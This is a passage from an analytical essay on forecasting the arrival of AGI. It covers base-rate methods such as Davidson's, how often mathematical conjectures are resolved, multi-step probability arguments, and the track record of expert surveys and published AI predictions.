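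On this basis, AGI has a 7% chance by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson averages these with estimates based on the computation in a human lifetime or in the evolution of animal brains, which brings the chance to 15%. Some of those estimates are high because they leave out nearly all the failures so far. They include only failures after someone has used as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks, on the grounds that nobody could have developed AGI with less.

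Davidson's cheaper scenario starts from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations and cost $4.6 million, and assumes that the price of computation will fall by a factor of 100. A $100 million run in 2036 would then use about 6.5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 nearly reached that in 2025, with an estimated 5 × 10^26. By this count, most of the trials that the scenario expected by 2036 have already taken place, and they failed if no current system is AGI.

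Davidson's final estimate initially gives equal weight to versions based on years, researchers and computation, then reduces the weight of those that assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic choices throughout lower the 2036 figure to about 1%, and optimistic ones raise it to 18%. Taking into account that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025 reduces the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

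### Conjectures and sudden jumps

Unsolved problems in mathematics offer better data than inventions because they usually have a clear starting date and people agree on when they were solved. Conjectures are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but haven't proved. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) takes conjectures from Wikipedia and records when each was proposed and, where applicable, resolved.

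Averaging the time taken to solve conjectures would underestimate the wait, because the hardest ones are still open. AI Impacts corrected for this with a standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 20 years and another after 80, while a third has been open for 50 years and a fourth for 150. One of the four was solved at 20 years, so the estimated share still open after that is three quarters. The third conjecture drops out of the calculation at 50 years, because it has been open only that long. That leaves two at 80 years, when one was solved, so the estimate falls to half of three quarters, or 37.5%.

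The result was a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that about half of the conjectures open at any time will be resolved within the next century. This is a chance of roughly 1/144 a year, slightly higher than the 1/170 that Davidson cites. The chance seems to stay about the same however long a conjecture has been open. If AGI behaved this way, 70 years of failure would be no reason to lower the estimate, and AGI would have a 6.7% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Davidson's formula, starting from 1/144, gives 4.5% because it lowers the estimate after each year of failure.

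AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort these figures. A conjecture proved within a month seldom becomes famous, so the list may make mathematics look slower than it is. A conjecture that nobody makes progress on may be forgotten, which would have the opposite effect. A conjecture also counts as resolved if someone disproves it, and the equivalent for AGI would be a proof that nobody can build it.

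The rate at which conjectures are resolved may no longer be constant either. Scientific American reports that language models have helped with problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of this help was a kind of advanced literature search, but in at least two cases a model solved an open problem with an original, valid proof. A rate measured when only people worked on conjectures could therefore be too low for future mathematics. If AI also speeds up AI research, base rates from older technologies could be too low for the same reason.

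In a separate investigation, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technology and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. A record that had been rising by 1 unit a year and then rose by 150 at once would count as a jump of about 150 years. Across roughly 40 trends, it found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. They included the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

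AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so ten in 40 is not the rate for technology in general. Large jumps appear to be uncommon, which somewhat supports ruling out AGI in the next few years if present systems are far from it. But they happen often enough that slow progress on some measure doesn't guarantee a long wait. A jump on one measure also may not make a technology more useful. For example, a new superconductor may work at a record temperature but be too brittle to make into cheap wire.

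### Missing failures and missing evidence

Davidson's list of 11 technologies and advances contains only successes. If these were the only serious attempts, half of all attempts would succeed within 75 years, and the first-trial probability would be about 1/76. If there were also 11 unlisted attempts that failed for at least 75 years, only a quarter of attempts would succeed in that time, and the first-trial probability would fall to about 1/226. With 99 unlisted failures, it would be about 1/1,400.

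Davidson lowers his cautious estimate to allow for this bias. His 1/300 is roughly the result if the 11 successes came from 27 attempts, but nobody has counted the attempts. A careful list of what scientists in 1920 were trying to build, including everything that never worked, would improve this forecast more than any refinement of the formula. Davidson suggests testing his method on such a list.

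The formula also treats research as a series of separate trials with a constant chance of success, although researchers learn from one year to the next. AGI clearly had less chance of arriving in 1957 than in 1970, because too much groundwork was missing. Davidson tested a version in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of AGI starts much lower in this version, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple version's, if both give AGI the same chance over the first century. This answers the objection for a forecaster who has no idea how many steps are left, but not for one who has good reason to think that many are.

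A more basic objection is that AGI may not belong to any of these classes. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, including very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last, so a forecaster who used this class would probably choose a much lower value. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*, argue that the debate over whether AGI will transform society is more a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change than a dispute about the technology. If so, a forecaster's choice of reference class may reflect a view of history they already held. Using several classes reduces this problem, but the forecaster still has to decide how to weight them.

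The method also deliberately ignores partial progress. In 2026 it gives the same estimate for a world with today's language models as for one where AI research had produced nothing since 1956, as long as both had used the same inputs. Davidson intended his result as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that AI capable of taking control from humanity was "pretty likely" to arrive within 20 years, a far higher probability than any based on his base rates alone.

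One can make the adjustment with odds. A 2.6% chance over ten years is odds of about 1 to 37. Suppose the progress of current systems is 20 times as likely if AGI arrives within that period as if it doesn't. The odds become 20 to 37, or a 35% chance. Someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/3,000 would go from 0.3% to only about 6% on the same evidence.

Sceptics can therefore dispute a high forecast by arguing that working designs are rare, which would make the starting odds low. Separately, they can argue that the factor of 20 should be closer to 1 because scores would have risen in much the same way even if the current approach could never produce artificial general intelligence.

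### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters avoid reference classes and list what would have to happen. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this method to argue that transformative AGI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. They gave each of ten conditions a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
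| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of a person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
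| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Their target is more demanding than AGI as defined here, which needs neither robots nor enough chips to replace workers everywhere. Without those two conditions, the product is about 1.4%.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 estimate by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was weak because a candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so he should have much more than a 50% chance in the later ones.

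Correlation between steps can greatly raise the chance that they all succeed. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 60% chance of success. If they are independent, all ten succeed 0.6% of the time. Now suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each step independently has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but all ten now succeed about 30% of the time. A forecaster would correctly give the first step a 60% chance, the second about 80% if the first succeeded, and the third about 90% if the first two succeeded.

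Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a reasonable defence, since they said explicitly that their probabilities were conditional. Long lists also aren't fallacious in themselves, since a rocket with a thousand essential parts will fail if any one of them does. But it is hard to properly imagine that six unlikely things have already happened and then judge the seventh, and people are reluctant to write down 98% for anything uncertain. Small errors like these compound across the ten steps. If we halve the chance of failure at each step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, the product rises from 0.4% to 12%.

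A list can also leave out alternative routes. Even if an AGI learnt no faster than a person, it could still spread quickly if companies copied one that had already learnt the job. A war that delayed research by three years would prevent AGI by 2043 only if AGI would otherwise have arrived after 2040. Critics still need to say which of the probabilities are too low, and by how much. The 16% for running costs lowers the product most. It looks pessimistic given that the cost of getting a given score on ARC-AGI-1 fell 400-fold in under a year, although a lower cost for solving puzzles doesn't guarantee a lower cost for a day's work.

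Davidson studied the same question with his own formula, treating AGI as a set of independent parts that researchers must all complete. He gave each part a first-trial probability of 50%, much higher than he thinks realistic for AGI as a whole, and assumed that researchers had worked on it for 64 years without success. The probability of AGI by 2036 was then 20% if one part was missing in 2020, 4% if two were missing, 0.8% if three were, and 0.03% if five were.

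These figures are the same whether the problem had only three parts to begin with or had 1,000, of which 997 are solved. The model treats the parts as independent, so solving 997 is no evidence that the last three will be easy. When Davidson made no assumption about how many parts were missing, and kept the chance of AGI in the first century of research at 25%, dividing the problem into 100 parts raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%. The extra parts made early success less likely, so more of the 25% fell in later years.

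The low figures come from assuming that several parts are still missing and that progress on one does nothing for the others. A long list of requirements therefore isn't enough by itself to make AGI unlikely soon. Scaling has improved language models at translation, programming and mathematics together, which is evidence that progress in different areas isn't completely independent. But learning permanently from experience could be a separate problem, since companies have normally fixed a model's parameters before releasing it, no matter how good it was at everything else.

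## The record of forecasts and expert judgements

Davidson's method deliberately leaves out what AI researchers think about their own field. Their opinions could still be useful evidence, because they know things about current systems that no base rate includes. Those opinions deserve more weight the better researchers have predicted what AI would do, and when.

### Always about twenty years away

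In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The earliest came from the 1950s. To compare the 95, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, and the 50% year if it gave one. If a prediction was about something slightly less or much more capable than a person, he used its date unadjusted.

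The dates often differed by fifty years or more, but 34 of the 95 predicted dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, a clear peak. One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the work seem important but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass anyone during their career. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life, which counts against another popular theory, that experts expect AI just in time to save them from death.

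Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala found these failed predictions strikingly similar to the rest. However, only fairly short-range predictions could have failed by 2012, since a prediction made in 1970 for 2050, for example, was still open.

Forecasters can keep saying "twenty years" without being wrong. If AGI always had a 50% chance of arriving within the next twenty years, the people who said so in 1960, 1980 and 2000 were all correct, and there was a 1 in 8 chance that all three periods would pass without it. The record is therefore evidence against these forecasters, but not overwhelming evidence.

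The study became known for another result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this to a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to identify experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's occupation.

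| Predictors | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected it to take over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

There are few predictions in each group, but AGI researchers seem to have been about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect success in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or people who thought AGI was close may have been more likely to work on it.

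Armstrong and Sotala also explain why we shouldn't expect AGI forecasts to show much skill. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but nobody has seen AGI arrive. People can often predict how long "grind" will take, meaning work they already know how to do, but they are much worse at predicting insights. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's speed, which treats the whole problem as grind. If the search-space argument is right, much of the problem requires insight instead.

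### Whether the early optimists were typical

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources to see whether early AI researchers were as over-optimistic as people say, and found that some were. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 a machine would be helping to design its own successors and science would be advancing explosively. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

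Other famous examples are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained many other errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Muehlhauser also doubts that this prediction was about human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those that need face-to-face contact. This defence is weak, because people can have a comparative advantage without being better at anything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him. Simon did say that machines would be capable of any work, and he was wrong.

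The only early survey that Muehlhauser found suggests that the optimists were not typical. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. More than half were too optimistic, unless AI had reached this level by 2022. But nearly three quarters expected a wait of over 20 years, in a period that people now remember for its hype. Muehlhauser writes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. The collection he examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

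That collection, closely related to the one Armstrong and Sotala used, is also weak because it draws heavily on a few groups. Of its 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews. A pattern in the forecast dates may reveal more about a few social circles than about AI researchers.

Some people recognised that the methods of the 1960s would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser read Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique expecting it to be poor and concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though he admits that he can't know whether it would have persuaded him without hindsight. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components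 share each function, a description that fits neural networks. Yet in 1963 he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He was right, since spectacular results took much longer than that.

Muehlhauser (2019) later reviewed long-range forecasts of all kinds in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score, and for others it was hard to find out what had happened. A general reputation for hype or good judgement is therefore difficult to test.

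### What researchers expect now

Fortune (March 2025) contrasted AI companies' claims with academics' views. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said AGI could come "as early as 2026". In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

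The question covers all current approaches, so this is a broader doubt than the view that language models won't lead to AGI. The question doesn't mention a date, so someone who expects AGI in five years because of a new idea could give the same answer as someone who expects it in two centuries. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether training a model to reason by reinforcement learning counts as scaling.

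AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion inside the leading companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the share who chose AGI was between these, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, about 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, as in the older tradition of AI.

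AI Impacts has run larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. It asks them when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is harder than AGI as defined here. In the combined forecasts, the date by which this had a 50% chance of happening was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023. The answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023 AI Impacts instead asked some respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably automate every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

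The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

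1. It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition requires more ability than the one used here but allows a higher cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

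Many people quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% to account for it gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which could differ from what is true. The institute had to reword its report on an earlier survey because it had presented predictions of the panel's future opinions as probabilities of the events themselves.

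The experts on the panel disagreed widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that this disagreement contributed about as much to the spread of forecasts as each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

### Forecasts of test scores

Those cautious forecasts are less convincing because the same panel underestimated recent progress on a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than earlier models had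 solved between them. The forecast was still much too low, but the error looks larger than it was because it comes from a difference of only two or three problems.

Other forecasts missed in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 forecasters, about half of them experts and half superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

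In 2021 forecasters working for the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on one of the same mathematics tests to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. These misses are correlated because language models produced all of the results. A forecaster who underestimated progress in language models would get every question wrong in the same way.

The panel's forecasts of METR's task horizons may also prove too low. In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters expected the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert gave a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from three hours to eight in about six months, so that forecast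 implies a sharp slowdown.

Progress has been slower than forecast in some areas. Steinhardt's forecasters slightly overestimated how quickly image classifiers would become resistant to deliberately misleading images. Levermore (2023) compared the forecasts in AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened since, and judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code but more slowly in games and robotics. He took the results as slight evidence that experts can tell which areas will advance fastest.

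Tests of current systems show that scores can improve faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure, so an expert could badly underestimate scores on a programming test and still be right that AGI will arrive in 2050. But an expert who predicts 2050 because they expect models to struggle with mathematics or programming now has a weaker case.

### Predictions that have come due

Both optimists and sceptics have made claims that people can now check.

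| Year | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion after 40 years |
| 1967 | Minsky: within a generation, the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | False |
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | True of some narrow tasks, but hospitals still need radiologists |
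| 2019 | Elon Musk: Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It had none |
| 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | False of software in general. Anthropic reported over 80% for its own code in May 2026 |
| 1960 | Yehoshua Bar-Hillel: no imaginable program will understand "The box was in the pen" in context | Language models normally do |
| 1997 | A scientist and Go enthusiast: computers may need a hundred years to beat people at Go | They needed 19 |
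| 2022 | Yann LeCun: no language model will learn from text that pushing a table moves the object on it | Models answered such questions correctly within about a year |

In these examples, the optimists were usually wrong about dates, and several of their predictions came true later or in part, whereas the sceptics in the table were wrong about what a program could ever do or how long it would take. As with the famous cases from AI's history, we can't tell from these examples how often either side errs.

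LeCun's prediction comes closest to testing a dead-end claim, because he named a method and a task he said it would never manage. He can reply that writing a correct sentence about a table isn't the same as knowing how objects move, and that a robot would need that knowledge. This may be true, but his original claim was easy to check because it was about the answer a model would give. If the claim is now about what the answer shows the model knows, it needs a different test.

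Forecasters can also choose claims that are hard to get wrong. Amodei's statement that AGI "could" come as early as 2026 will not be false if AGI comes later. Someone who predicted every January since 1956 that AGI would not arrive that year would have been right every time, and would be wrong only in the year it arrives. Such a record deserves little credit, since a forecaster who gave AGI a modest chance each year would also have expected decades without it.

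### Forecasters who score themselves

A few people publish dated predictions and later check them. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks listed predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every New Year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime. For example, he expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. His cautious predictions about self-driving cars have been much more accurate than the promises of the companies developing them. He also predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction.

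Brooks deserves credit for making predictions that can be proved wrong. But a "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct every year until the event happens, so a long list of them will score well for years even if some dates are decades too late. His scorecard is good evidence that he can recognise hype about products, but it isn't yet good evidence about a date like 2048.

Forecasters can also be generous when they score their own predictions. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. When Armstrong had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, they rated fewer than half as true or weakly true.

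Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, reviewed his forecasts for 2017 and found signs of overconfidence. He also found some of his wording too loose to score, such as a prediction of "impressive" progress, and asked specialists to help him judge the results. Even carefully written questions can take years to resolve. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed 111 questions about AI that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from a forecasting website in 2019. Four years later, 69 had been resolved.

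### Why the main claim remains open

The claim that present methods won't lead to AGI has no date, so it can't fail by missing a deadline, as Simon's chess prediction did. It would be refuted if somebody reached AGI by extending present methods, though people disagree about what counts as an extension. Each year without AGI supports the claim slightly but never proves it. The opposite claim, that present methods will eventually produce AGI, is just as hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that more computation is needed.

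Resolved predictions about tasks can provide indirect evidence about the search-space argument. Suppose a sceptic thinks language models lack some ability and therefore gives them only a 10% chance of passing a certain test within two years, while an optimist gives them 70%. If the models pass, the odds move sevenfold towards the optimist's account of what they can do. If they fail, the odds move threefold towards the sceptic's. If a sceptic instead says in advance that models might pass any particular test without being general, a pass isn't evidence against that view, but the sceptic also can't claim a failure as support.

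In 2024, Brundage and the sceptic Gary Marcus bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing long bug-free programs and Oscar-calibre screenplays. The result will show which of them better judged the pace of progress on those tasks. But Marcus could be right that AGI needs something new even if he loses, and Brundage could lose only because the last few tasks took until 2029.
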